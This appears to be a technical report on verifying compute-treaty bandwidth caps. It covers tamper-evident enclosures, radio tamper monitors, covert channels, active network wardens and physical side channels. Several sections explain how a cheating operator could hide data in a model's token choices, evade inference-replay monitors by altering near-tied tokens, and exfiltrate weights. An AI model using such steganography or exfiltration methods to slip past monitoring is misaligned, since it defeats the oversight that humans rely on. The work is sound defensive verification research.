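Cameras can catch some attempts to bypass a seal. They show who opened a door, what that person carried and which cable they touched. They can't see inside a closed server. One rack can also block the view of another, so each aisle needs several camera angles.

The prover controls the building and could replace live video with an old recording. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) warn in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* that it may be difficult to show that surveillance data come from the right place and aren't pre-recorded. One precaution is to place a display in the camera's view and have the verifier choose the number it shows. But video software can now insert a number into old footage, so the camera also needs a sealed case and a secret key to sign each image.

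The prover may not want foreign inspectors to have video of its hardware, so the recordings could stay in the building, where both sides would review agreed parts of them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, along with door controls whose records outsiders could verify. Reviewers could use the door records to find the few minutes of video they need to watch.

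High-security facilities already have some of the necessary building features. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting valuable models, calls for double-door entry vestibules that stop one person from following another inside, protected cable runs and, for the most sensitive systems, shielded racks. These measures are meant to protect the owner's secrets from intruders. Under a bandwidth cap, the owner is the one who might cheat, so the verifier would also need its own records of door use.

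### Cases with an electrical fingerprint

A seal protects only the opening it is attached to, so someone could cut through the side of the case instead. Makers of security equipment deal with this by wrapping a device in a mesh of fine conducting tracks. Drilling through the mesh is likely to break a track, and a battery-powered circuit then raises an alarm or erases the device's secrets.

More recent designs derive a cryptographic key from the mesh itself. Small manufacturing variations give every mesh slightly different electrical properties that nobody can reproduce exactly, a feature called a physically unclonable function (PUF). When the device starts, it measures these properties and computes the key from them. If someone has damaged the mesh, the key comes out wrong. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler et al., 2019) describes protective covers built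 this way.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a related design that wraps the whole device in an envelope about 0.3 millimetres thick. The envelope contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes, and the device measures how strongly the layers interact electrically. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes and removes 80 bits of information from the raw fingerprint. An attacker trying to guess the missing bits would face about 10²⁴ possibilities. Measurements of how the fingerprints varied across 50 envelopes and 115 covers support the claim that fingerprints are hard to guess, but the paper doesn't give a detection rate for attacks or a false-alarm rate.

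*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) explains that a device with such a fingerprint can be switched off completely, whereas an older mesh needs constant power. The verifier could therefore ship a limiter with this fingerprint without a battery, and if someone opened it on the way, it could not sign its byte counts when the operator switched it on.

The envelope measures only 18.5 by 9 centimetres, and wrapping a whole AI server would be much harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers boundaries ranging from a single chip to a full rack, but notes that existing protection would have to be adapted to the size and heat of AI hardware. TamperSec, a company founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing protective enclosures for AI hardware. The company claims in a job advertisement that its product prevents even nanometre-scale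 modifications to AI chips, but the advertisement contains no test results.

A fingerprint is of little use if someone can alter the program that checks it, so the rest of the system matters as much as the fingerprint. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor criticise recent research on protecting circuit boards because it rarely discusses implementation errors or the wider security design.

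### Monitoring a case with radio waves

A monitor can use radio waves to check a whole server for changes without the server being wrapped. One antenna inside the metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off everything inside, so a new object changes the received signal. The monitor compares each reading with a reference and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a ten-day test of the method on a running server. A robot repeatedly pushed a metal needle 1 millimetre thick 40 millimetres deep through holes in the lid. Meanwhile, the processors alternated between idle and full load, which changed the temperature and fan speeds. Before the test, the monitor took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

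With laboratory equipment, the monitor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, or 97 to 99 percent. With a pair of radio chips costing less than five dollars each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions, or 77 to 92 percent. Neither setup produced false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to avoid them, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse.

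Ten days of results from one server are also weak evidence of how many false alarms a large hall would produce. A hall of 100,000 GPUs has about 25,000 compute trays. Even if each tray raised one false alarm a year, guards would have to investigate about 68 a day.

The 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions in total, and protecting the other 53 would have required more antennas. Sensitivity was also lower near the walls of the case.

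A network card added to get around a bandwidth cap would be much larger than the needle Staat and colleagues tested, so it should be easier to detect. But they tested only metal objects, and a thin optical fibre contains no metal. The method might therefore detect the card at the end of a hidden fibre but miss the fibre itself.

The monitor can also become a hidden link, because its cheap chips are ordinary data radios. The researchers ran them at 6.8 Mbit/s, so a rack with one pair in each of its 18 trays could in principle send over 100 Mbit/s if the signals escaped and didn't interfere with each other. That is well above the 10 Mbit/s per pod that a strict verifier should try to exclude. The metal cases would block much of the signal, but inspectors would still have to treat every monitor as a possible transmitter.

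In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) list further weaknesses, including signals manipulated by an attacker, background noise and legal limits on radio bandwidth. They found that adding a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves made the monitor more sensitive and more robust.

### Monitoring a room from a distance

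Tobisch and colleagues extended the method to a whole room, using a six-metre steel container with empty drums inside. They installed 20 small motorised mirrors, each with 200 possible positions. Before leaving, the verifier sets the mirrors to many random combinations and secretly records the radio signal for each. Later, it sends one of these combinations over the network, and the prover has to return the matching signal quickly. If the room has changed, the signal won't match. The prover can't replay an old recording because it doesn't know which combination will come next.

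Over four weeks, the signals stayed stable enough to recognise. Moving a drum by about a millimetre produced a mismatch more than three standard deviations above the average normal variation. The researchers reported this threshold instead of a count of detected changes and false alarms. If the normal variation follows a bell curve, about one honest answer in 740 would exceed the threshold by chance, or about two false alarms a day at one question a minute. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce this to about one a year, but only if the errors were independent, and a slow change in temperature could easily cause several in succession.

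The prover could also try to learn the room's behaviour and then forge the answers. The researchers trained neural networks to do this, and estimate that an attacker would need about 11 million measurements to defeat 20 mirrors, which would take about eight weeks without pausing. A datacenter full of AI chips wouldn't speed this up, because the prover can measure only one combination of mirrors at a time. But eight weeks is shorter than a three-month training run, so the verifier would need either more mirrors or, every few weeks, a new secret list and a rearranged room.

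Tobisch and colleagues mention datacenters as a possible use, but a working hall is not much like a sealed container, because fans spin and technicians walk through and move equipment. A locked store of spare parts or a cabinet of limiters would be more suitable.

### Guards or self-destructing hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof case surrounds each AI chip and its secure processor. If someone interferes with the case, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to make the AI chip permanently unusable. With such hardware, a verifier could depend much less on people in the building, which would also reassure a prover worried about spies.

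Cankaya doubts that seals and fingerprints will be enough, because no one knows everything a highly capable state can do, and expects that full protection against such an adversary will not arrive soon, if ever. Seals and fingerprints are useful extra layers, but the datacenter also needs cameras, sensors or vetted guards. In Cankaya's plan, the verifier continuously monitors who enters, which devices they handle, the cabling of its own equipment and the outer perimeter. Inspectors check any seals only occasionally, at random.

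The best evidence for self-protecting hardware comes from hardware security modules, the small devices that banks and cloud companies use to guard their cryptographic keys. Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module. But researchers had used needles to bypass the protection in two models of card payment terminal, and manufacturers keep most details of their designs secret. This record is encouraging for small, expensive devices, but it is weaker evidence for thousands of large, hot servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, developers demonstrated an early prototype of the self-protecting design in November 2024, but it was not ready for use.

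False alarms are a strong argument against destroying chips. If each case gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would lose about a tenth of its chips annually. Erasing a chip's keys is much cheaper, because inspectors could examine the chip and issue new keys. Destroying the chip also doesn't address an extra cable outside the case, which is the most likely violation when the cap is enforced on cables.

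A prover could bribe or deceive guards, and the guards might learn secrets. Still, Cankaya's position seems better supported for now, especially for an agreement that has to cover existing servers. Cankaya and colleagues likewise assume physical monitoring for their gateway, though they don't design it. Self-protecting hardware would be most useful in the limiter, which is small and cheap to replace. If someone opened the limiter, it could erase its keys and block the uplink.

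Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a datacenter is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security needed to protect model weights. Keeping out hidden cables probably requires a level of security between the two, since a cable is easier to carry than a server but harder to hide than a file.

### Replacing a failed server

Continuity is hardest to maintain during repairs, because someone has to open the rack and change its contents. If a tray with four GPUs fails in a 72-GPU rack, the parties need an unbroken chain of custody, a record of who held each part at every moment.

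| Step | How the chain could break | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the fault | The prover invents a fault to get the rack opened | Test the removed tray and look for racks with unusually many repairs |
| Choosing a spare | The prover has altered a spare for this rack | Pick one at random from a sealed store of inspected spares |
| Entering the hall | A technician brings in a radio or a drive | Search people and tools on entry and exit |
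| Opening the rack | Cutting the seal destroys evidence of an earlier break-in | Photograph and examine the seal first |
| Removing the tray | Someone moves a cable to another pod | Film the work and compare every plug with the cable map |
| Handling the drives | A drive carries data to another pod | Count the drives, then wipe or destroy them while both sides watch |
| Fitting the spare | Someone swaps it on the way from the store | Check serial numbers, weight, cards and drives at the rack |
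| Closing the rack | The new reference reading includes a hidden change | Inspect the rack before taking the reading and fitting a new seal |
| Taking away the failed tray | Working GPUs go to an undeclared site | Track serial numbers until the GPUs return or both sides see them destroyed |

Spares need particular care because they could be altered before they are installed. Staat and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that the US National Security Agency could intercept equipment in transit and alter it in ways the recipient would be very unlikely to notice. If inspectors choose each replacement at random from 500 spares, a cheater who has altered one unit has only a 1 in 500 chance that it will go into the intended rack. Random selection doesn't help if all 500 are altered, so inspectors also need to take some of them apart.

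After a legitimate opening, a radio monitor can take a new reference reading, whereas a mesh can't be opened and sealed again. Staat and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also creates a risk that is easy to overlook. The monitor can only detect changes from its reference, so if a technician adds a hidden card during a repair and then resets the monitor, the new reference will include the card and the monitor won't detect it.

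Only the prover's technicians should touch the hardware, as during inspections. One inspector could watch the technician's hands while another checks the parts against the list.

Repairs would keep the inspectors busy. If each of the 25,000 trays needed opening once every two years, which is only a guess, the hall would have about 34 repairs a day. If each repair took two inspectors an hour, about nine inspectors would need to be on duty every day. The operator could instead do all the repairs on one day a week, so that the racks stayed closed on the other six. Each failed tray would then wait three or four days on average, and about 120 trays, or 0.5 percent of the total, would be out of use at any time.

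## Looking for hidden messages inside permitted traffic

An operator can obey the bandwidth cap and still send hidden messages through the uplink. How much this matters depends on the rule. If the rule limits only the rate and the limiter counts every byte, a message hidden inside a packet already counts toward the cap, so hiding it doesn't let the operator send more data.

If the agreement also restricts what may pass through the uplink or who may receive it, hidden messages can break that rule while using only a tiny fraction of the cap. This applies to agreements about which models may run, and perhaps to Lucid Computing's design, which may have to allow only ordinary requests and answers.

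### What a byte count misses

A pod can send information without adding any bytes by varying the time between packets. A short gap could stand for 0 and a long gap for 1. This is a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not declared to carry it. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites an upper limit of 81,913 bits per second for this kind of channel on a 1 Gbit/s link carrying 1,518-byte packets, or about one bit per packet. That would add less than 0.01 percent to Lucid Computing's cap.

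A low cap on a fast socket leaves more room for timing signals, because the line is silent most of the time. Suppose the cap is 1 Mbit/s and the socket can carry 10 Gbit/s. The pod can send about 1,500 of the smallest packets each second and can start each one at any of roughly 840,000 moments. The choice of moment conveys about 20 bits per packet, or about 30 kbit/s in total, which is 3 percent of the cap. A real cheater would get less, because this calculation assumes a receiver with perfect timing.

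Light offers a much bigger loophole, because a rigged transmitter could add a second colour to the fibre or signal through the light's polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). A receiver built for the declared signal might not detect this, and an extra colour could carry as much data as the first. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, where Cankaya works, suggests using the verifier's equipment at the edge of each pod to turn the light into an electrical signal and then produce new light from it. Only the data that the equipment had read would get through.

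If the agreement caps only the data rate, a limiter that stores and retransmits each packet needs little further protection against hidden messages. The rest of the problem arises only when the agreement also covers the traffic's content or destination.

### The prisoners and the warden

Arms control produced one of the founding ideas in this field. In his history of the subject, the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons traced it to a system that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union count how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The Soviets needed digitally signed messages that they could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry a few secret bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

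Simmons called this a subliminal channel and explained it with a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange messages but reads everything, so they hide their escape plan inside messages that look innocent. Later researchers considered a more active warden who rewrites the messages to destroy anything hidden in them.

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a related difficulty, the confinement problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't leak the data to its author. Even if its messages are blocked, the program could make the computer alternately busy and idle, and another program could read the pattern. The verifier's problem is similar, except that the prover owns the computers and wants the leak.

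### Where information can hide

Cankaya estimates the capacity of a covert channel by multiplying two numbers:

capacity = free bits per event × events per second

A free bit is one the sender can choose and the verifier cannot predict. The table applies the formula to unprotected traffic.

| Hiding place | Free bits per event | Assumed events per second | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet timing | About 1 per packet | 82,000 large packets | 82 kbit/s |
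| Port number of an outgoing connection | About 15 | 1,000 connections | 15 kbit/s |
| Starting sequence number | 32 | 1,000 connections | 32 kbit/s |
| Padding in a short packet | 48 | 1,000 short packets | 48 kbit/s |
| Random value that opens an encrypted session | Up to 256 | 1,000 sessions | 256 kbit/s |
| Order of 1,000 packets from different connections | About 8,500 | 100 batches | 850 kbit/s |
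| Diagnostic readings | 8 | 12,500 readings | 100 kbit/s |
| Tokens in a model's answers | Up to 17 | 100 million tokens | 1.7 Gbit/s |

The event rates are mostly illustrative, and the rows describe systems of different sizes, so their capacities can't be meaningfully added. A port number identifies the program a packet belongs to, and a sequence number lets the receiver put data back in order. Both are in the header, the addressing information at the front of a packet. Padding is filler that brings a short packet up to the minimum size.

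The verifier can reduce either number in the formula. The parties could fix the format and order of every message, round temperature readings, or send one diagnostic summary an hour instead of a reading every second. Existing standards do something similar for digital signatures by encoding equivalent documents as the same sequence of bytes.

Cankaya estimates that, with such restrictions, about 100 bits per second of covert capacity would remain at the edge of a large datacenter. Nobody has tested this figure against real traffic, and Cankaya describes the numbers behind it as "informed guesses at best".

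Even 100 bits per second would be useful to a cheater for some purposes. At 16 bits per token, that is about 540,000 tokens a day, or roughly 400,000 words of English. But sending the 47 GB update from the earlier joint training example would take more than a century at that rate.

### The Secure Gateway Device

An active warden is a device that receives traffic, rewrites the parts the sender was free to choose, and sends it on. Cankaya and colleagues combine one with hashing of packet contents in their Secure Gateway Device. They place it at the edge of the building, just inside the point where encryption from the outside world ends. An agreement that restricts what pods may send each other would need the same functions at the edge of each pod.

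Before any packets arrive, the device prepares a store of random numbers. Zeros are good enough for padding, but some header fields have to be unpredictable. If an outsider could guess a connection's starting sequence number, he could insert false data into the connection. Yet whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore choose them together with a coin-flip protocol, the same method that could pick racks for inspection:

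1. Each side's device picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of it. The hash commits the device to the number without revealing it.
2. Once both hashes are public, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101.

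The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. In practice, the numbers have to be much longer than four bits, or a cheater could hash all 16 possibilities and find the match. The warden uses the results in a fixed order, so nobody can save a convenient value for a particular packet. The side that reveals last still learns the result first and could refuse to continue, so the parties would have to count such refusals as faults and limit them.

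When a server sends a packet, the warden sets the padding to zero and replaces the port and sequence numbers with the prepared values. It keeps a record of the originals so that replies still reach the right place. For example, if a server starts a connection at sequence number 5,000 and the warden substitutes 90,000, the warden adds 85,000 to every later sequence number going out and subtracts it from the acknowledgements coming back. The record for each connection takes about 200 bytes.

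The warden also holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. This erases the original gaps between packets, but the servers can still signal through the number of packets they send in each 10-millisecond window. A 100 Gbit/s link fits up to 625,000 200-byte packets in a window, so the count can carry about 19 bits, or 1.9 kbit/s. The servers can also signal through the order of packets from different connections, which could carry far more. To close both channels, Cankaya and colleagues would fix the number of packets per connection in each window and have the warden set the order. A cheater could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

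Through passive optical splitters, both sides can confirm that the warden used the agreed values.

The device also hashes the packet contents in groups. If the groups were too small, the verifier could find out what customers had received by hashing millions of likely phrases and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could recover any ordinary phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the disks to store a year of the prover's own records would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the datacenter.

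Encryption inside the building complicates the design. The device can hash encrypted data, and the prover can later give the keys to an isolated facility, but a cheater could hide a message in the choice of key. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides might choose keys by coin flip as well. The verifier's device would then know the keys, so the prover would need to be sure that the device couldn't send them out.

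Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, far too slow for a 1 Gbit/s uplink. The evidence for some of its parts is better. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden, NetWarden, from a reprogrammed network switch, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it as proof that wardens can handle 100 Gbit/s. But all earlier wardens rely on one trusted operator. A treaty would probably need a warden with its logic fixed in an FPGA, and according to Cankaya no one has made one yet.

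### Sending at a constant rate

A simpler way to hide timing is to send the same amount of data all the time. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean et al., 2025) uses this method for a modern version of Lampson's problem, in which a company rents cloud servers to process confidential data but trusts neither the cloud provider's software nor the many programs that handle the data. Each server's only network connection is a DPU, the kind of programmable network card that could also limit traffic from individual trays. The card sends encrypted packets of one size at fixed intervals. If the server has nothing to send, the card sends dummy data, which an observer on the network can't distinguish from real data.

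The card must also keep the server from disturbing its timing. When the researchers overloaded the server's memory on an ordinary connection, the average delay rose by 44 percent, from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. A malicious program could use that difference to signal. When the card sent data from its own memory instead, the same overload raised the delay only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

The slowdown was small for work that didn't need quick replies. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer. At the batch size that gave the highest output, the system generated 1.4 percent fewer tokens per second, and at other batch sizes the loss ranged from 0.2 to 8.5 percent. Network throughput fell more, by 17 to 39 percent, but this had less effect on overall speed because the chips spent most of their time computing. These results come from two servers with one older GPU each, so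 they are weak evidence about a full rack of modern chips. Lee and colleagues consider the system less suitable for chatbots, because the lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict.

Constant-rate sending would suit a pure rate cap well, because it removes timing signals and the limiter counts everything else. It doesn't help if the rule covers content, because the prover may own the receiving computer and can decrypt whatever arrives. Lee and colleagues also assume that the hardware can be trusted, the building is secure and the server has no other network card, all of which the verifier would have to establish in a treaty.

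### Replaying the model's answers

The warden can rewrite headers without affecting users, but it can't freely rewrite the model's answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a cheater can use those choices to encode a hidden message. For example, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1.

The main defence is to regenerate a sample of answers on a machine that the verifier trusts. The model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so the trusted machine should produce the same answer if it uses the same model, prompt and seed. A different token would suggest tampering.

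Honest replays don't match perfectly, however, because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tolerates these small differences. For one model with 30 billion weights, the test reduced the information a cheater could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, which would make stealing a model at least 200 times slower.

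Cankaya and colleagues convert this result to about 0.1 bit per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs working at full speed would still leak about 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. A datacenter producing 100 million tokens a second would leak up to 10 Mbit/s, several times the 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s needed to smuggle out 0.1 percent of its output. The 10 Mbit/s rate is also about 100,000 times Cankaya's estimate of 100 bits per second, so that estimate seems to assume almost exact replay.

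Imperfect replay does much more to prevent joint training. At 1,000 tokens per second per GPU, a pod of 72 GPUs could hide about 7 kbit/s of data in its answers. At that rate, a 47 GB update would take more than a year and a half to leave the pod, compared with about six minutes at the full 1 Gbit/s. Replay could therefore prevent joint training of the smaller models for which Lucid Computing's cap is too high, provided that the verifier checked each pod's outgoing traffic and allowed only text it could replay.

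A patient cheater can try to stay within the normal rate of mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured that rate on four models. Honest replays differed on 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens, and 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one difference, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Rinberg and colleagues' test flagged nearly every honest stream of answers when the researchers used it as an alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous.

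Their own method collects evidence over many answers. It gives more weight to a mismatch when the two leading tokens were not close in score, because rounding is then unlikely to explain the mismatch. The evidence score starts at 1, rises when suspicious answers are more common than in honest traffic, and falls when they aren't. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. If conditions match those used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

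This method caught every simulated cheater who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A cheater who knew the seed could be harder to catch by altering only tokens that were nearly tied. The monitor always caught such a cheater within 250 answers for one 32-billion-weight model at 0.026 bits per token, but never did so for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, even at 0.030 bits per token.

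The stronger cheater is the realistic one under a treaty, because the prover runs the servers and can normally see the seed. At 0.030 bits per token, a datacenter producing 100 million tokens a second could leak about 3 Mbit/s. Monitoring more than 250 answers might catch some of these leaks. But the method needs honest traffic for calibration, and a prover who supplied it would have a reason to make its hardware look noisy.

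Exact replay would be a much better solution, because any mismatch would then need an explanation. According to Cankaya, the prover would have to record the hardware model, the exact weights, the software versions and how it divided the work among chips. It would also have to log the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, because that changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this approach on a model with 4 billion weights. If it works at full scale, inspectors will only need to replay a random sample. If a cheater altered one answer in 1,000, replaying 3,000 random answers would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered answer.

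The warden could also choose the tokens itself. For each token, the server would send the scores of about 50 candidates, and the warden would return its choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 0.02 percent to the time per token. They also suggest adding just enough noise to the scores to mask rounding differences. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would stop a server that deliberately falsified its scores.

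### Prompts, diagnostics and failures

None of these methods controls incoming traffic. Anyone working for the prover can pose as a customer and hide instructions in a prompt, an image or an uploaded file. A warden could in principle reword prompts while keeping their meaning, but the answers might get worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to future research. Their device can make it harder to get results out but doesn't stop the servers from doing secret work. This matters less for joint training, because every update must leave one pod before it can enter another.

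Diagnostic data needs its own rules because inspectors can't recompute the exact temperature of a chip or speed of a fan. A cheater could therefore hide bits in the last digits of these readings. The gateway doesn't remove the hidden bits, but it hashes the data so that inspectors can check later whether the prover sent more unpredictable readings than the agreement allows.

A cheating prover could also signal by cutting an answer short and blaming a hardware failure. If an answer may be up to 8,000 tokens long, the stopping point can convey about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, based on failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3. That allows only about 1 kilobit a day unless the prover fakes many more failures, which inspectors could notice. The warden could also interrupt some answers at random so that outsiders couldn't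 tell a signal from noise, but some customers would have to ask again.

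## Looking for links outside the permitted cable

Two pods can exchange data without a declared cable if one gives off a signal that the other can pick up. Ordinary servers leak radio waves, sound, light and heat as they work, and software can vary these leaks to carry a message. The prover could also install a radio, a laser or an extra fibre. An extra fibre can carry over a million times as much data as the fastest known leak.

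How fast a hidden link must be to matter depends on what the agreement restricts. To enforce the bandwidth cap alone, the verifier has to rule out links of roughly 1 Gbit/s or more per pod if the model spans several pods, or 10 Mbit/s or more if it fits in one. If the agreement also controls what the chips work on, a hidden link of 2.3 kbit/s per pod would be enough to smuggle out a thousandth of the answers.

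### What ordinary servers give off

Most of the evidence comes from research on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. Hidden software makes some part of the computer work harder at certain moments, and a nearby receiver detects the change. Channels like this, which need no data cable, are called physical side channels.

The fastest of these links use a computer's memory, which runs on a clock that emits radio waves. The waves change slightly when the processor reads or writes data. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos measured the highest known rate for unmodified hardware, using ordinary desktop computers. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) reported much lower rates, which Cankaya uses to judge the danger to datacenters. Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has made many of the measurements in this field, including those of low-frequency radio from a changing workload in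 *COVID-bit* (2022) and sound from a power supply in *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020).

*PowerHammer* (2018) describes reading a computer's workload from the current in its power cable, and *xLED* (2017) describes signalling with a router's status lights. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (2026), Xiao, Feng and Han tested three gaming GPUs, the closest of these devices to AI hardware. The paper also lists earlier results for fan noise and heat.

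| Source of the signal | Measured rate | Position of the receiver | Times slower than 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory (Zhan and colleagues) | 300,000 bit/s | Beside the computer | 33 |
| Radio from memory (Zhan and colleagues) | 100,000 bit/s | Behind 15 cm of concrete | 100 |
| Radio from memory (Guri) | 1,000 bit/s | 3 m away | 10,000 |
| Radio from memory (Guri) | 100 bit/s | 7 m away | 100,000 |
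| Low-frequency radio | 1,000 bit/s | About 2 m away | 10,000 |
| Radio from GPU memory | 133 bit/s | 14 m away, no shielding | 75,000 |
| Magnetic field from GPU power wires | 133 bit/s | 10 cm away | 75,000 |
| Router status light | About 1,400 bit/s | In line of sight, with a light sensor | 7,000 |
| Power draw of a server | 100 bit/s | On the server's power cable | 100,000 |
| Power draw of a desktop | 10 bit/s | At the floor's electrical panel | 1 million |
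| Sound from a power supply | 50 bit/s | 5 m away | 200,000 |
| Fan noise | 0.25 bit/s | 1 m away | 40 million |
| Heat | 0.002 bit/s | 40 cm away | 5 billion |

Software can also make a machine vibrate, and *SmartAttack* (2025) mentions that motion sensors in nearby devices can detect this. If the vibration comes from fans, signalling this way is presumably about as slow as signalling with fan noise, because a fan takes time to change speed. *Bit2Watt* (2026) reports signalling through a GPU's power draw at 100 bit/s (one bit every 10 milliseconds), the same rate as the older result for a server.

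None of these channels is fast enough for joint training, but the margin for memory is smaller than the speed of one tray suggests. If all 18 trays in a rack could send 300,000 bit/s at once, they would reach 5.4 Mbit/s, more than half the 10 Mbit/s threshold. Their signals would probably interfere, since identical trays use the same clock frequencies. But Zhan and colleagues' result was 75 times faster than the previous record, so the further 33-fold increase that would bring a single tray to the threshold is conceivable. A thin metal barrier would restore much of the margin.

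Memory emission is already fast enough to smuggle out answers. A single server transmitting at Zhan and colleagues' top rate would send 130 times the 2.3 kbit/s needed per pod. Cankaya considers physical side channels negligible if the datacenter has some basic defences, but counts 1,000 bit/s among the fastest rates. Memory emission can be 300 times faster than that, so much more depends on those defences.

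It is unclear whether these rates would hold in a real datacenter. Yu, Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work on memory emission for assuming an ideal radio environment and equipment that stays still. Zhan and colleagues repeated one of Guri's earlier methods in an ordinary office with a cheaper receiver. At 1,000 bit/s, they got 4.7 percent of the bits wrong, compared with under 0.1 percent in the original test. Through a concrete wall, the error rate rose to 38 percent, which makes the link close to useless. A hall with thousands of similar servers would be much noisier than an office. However, a state could build far better receivers than these researchers had and leave them in the next rack for months.

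Joint training also requires data to enter each pod. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, tested 14 small devices that had no radio, including a drone and several cryptocurrency wallets. All could pick up radio signals through the wiring on their circuit boards. One received 1,000 bit/s without errors from 20 metres away, and the highest rate was 100,000 bit/s. Servers contain small controllers too, so removing every antenna might not keep instructions out, though it would still keep out anything as large as a model update.

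### Transmitters installed on purpose

The rates are very different once the prover adds equipment designed to communicate. The first five rows below give typical figures for commercial products, and the rest give laboratory results or estimates that MIRI collected.

| Equipment | Rate | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra optical fibre | 400 to 800 Gbit/s | Needs a continuous path for the fibre |
| Laser through the air | 10 Gbit/s or more | Needs line of sight |
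| 60 GHz radio | Several Gbit/s | Walls and metal block it easily |
| Wi-Fi | About 1 Gbit/s | Works across a room |
| Power-line adapter | Tens to hundreds of Mbit/s | Filters block it |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 Mbit/s | Needs devices pressed against clean, flat metal |
| Sound through steel and water | 4 Mbit/s | Tested across the layers, not along a pipe |
| Voltage in cooling water | Up to about 1.5 Mbit/s | Calculated, not measured |
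| Ultrasound through the air | 0.8 Mbit/s at 0.7 m, 0.18 Mbit/s at 6 m | Needs exposed transmitters |

In Lucid Computing's example, each pod needs about 94 Gbit/s to train at full speed, so one hidden 400 Gbit/s fibre per pod would remove the slowdown. The parts are easy to get. According to Cankaya, manufacturers shipped more than 20 million transceivers for 400 or 800 Gbit/s in 2024. Even Wi-Fi would reduce the slowdown from about 1,500 times to about 90 times. Enforcing the bandwidth cap therefore depends much more on finding installed transmitters than on preventing leaks from ordinary parts.

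In espionage, too, planted devices are simpler and much more common than attacks on stray radio signals, according to *Side Channels*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. *TEMPEST* began as a US codename for the study of stray signals from electronic equipment, and from the 1960s NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding against them. After the Cold War, people realised that usually nobody had been listening. Planted devices were a real threat. In 1984, for example, Americans found 16 bugs inside typewriters at their embassy in Moscow, each of which stored eight keystrokes and then sent them in a short burst. A leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA) included a USB connector with a radio transmitter inside, as Guri, Monitz and Elovici note in *USBee* (2016).

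Governments now save money by rating equipment according to how far away an eavesdropper could use its signals. The limits are 1 metre for Zone 0, 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 metres for Zone 2 and 1,200 metres for Zone 3. Ordinary commercial equipment is usually Zone 2, so a government can keep its most sensitive machines away from the fence instead of shielding everything.

A verifier can't rely on these ratings, because they measure what a machine leaks by accident. An owner subject to the cap may have altered the machine to leak more and put a receiver a metre away.

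### MIRI's plan for limiting hidden links

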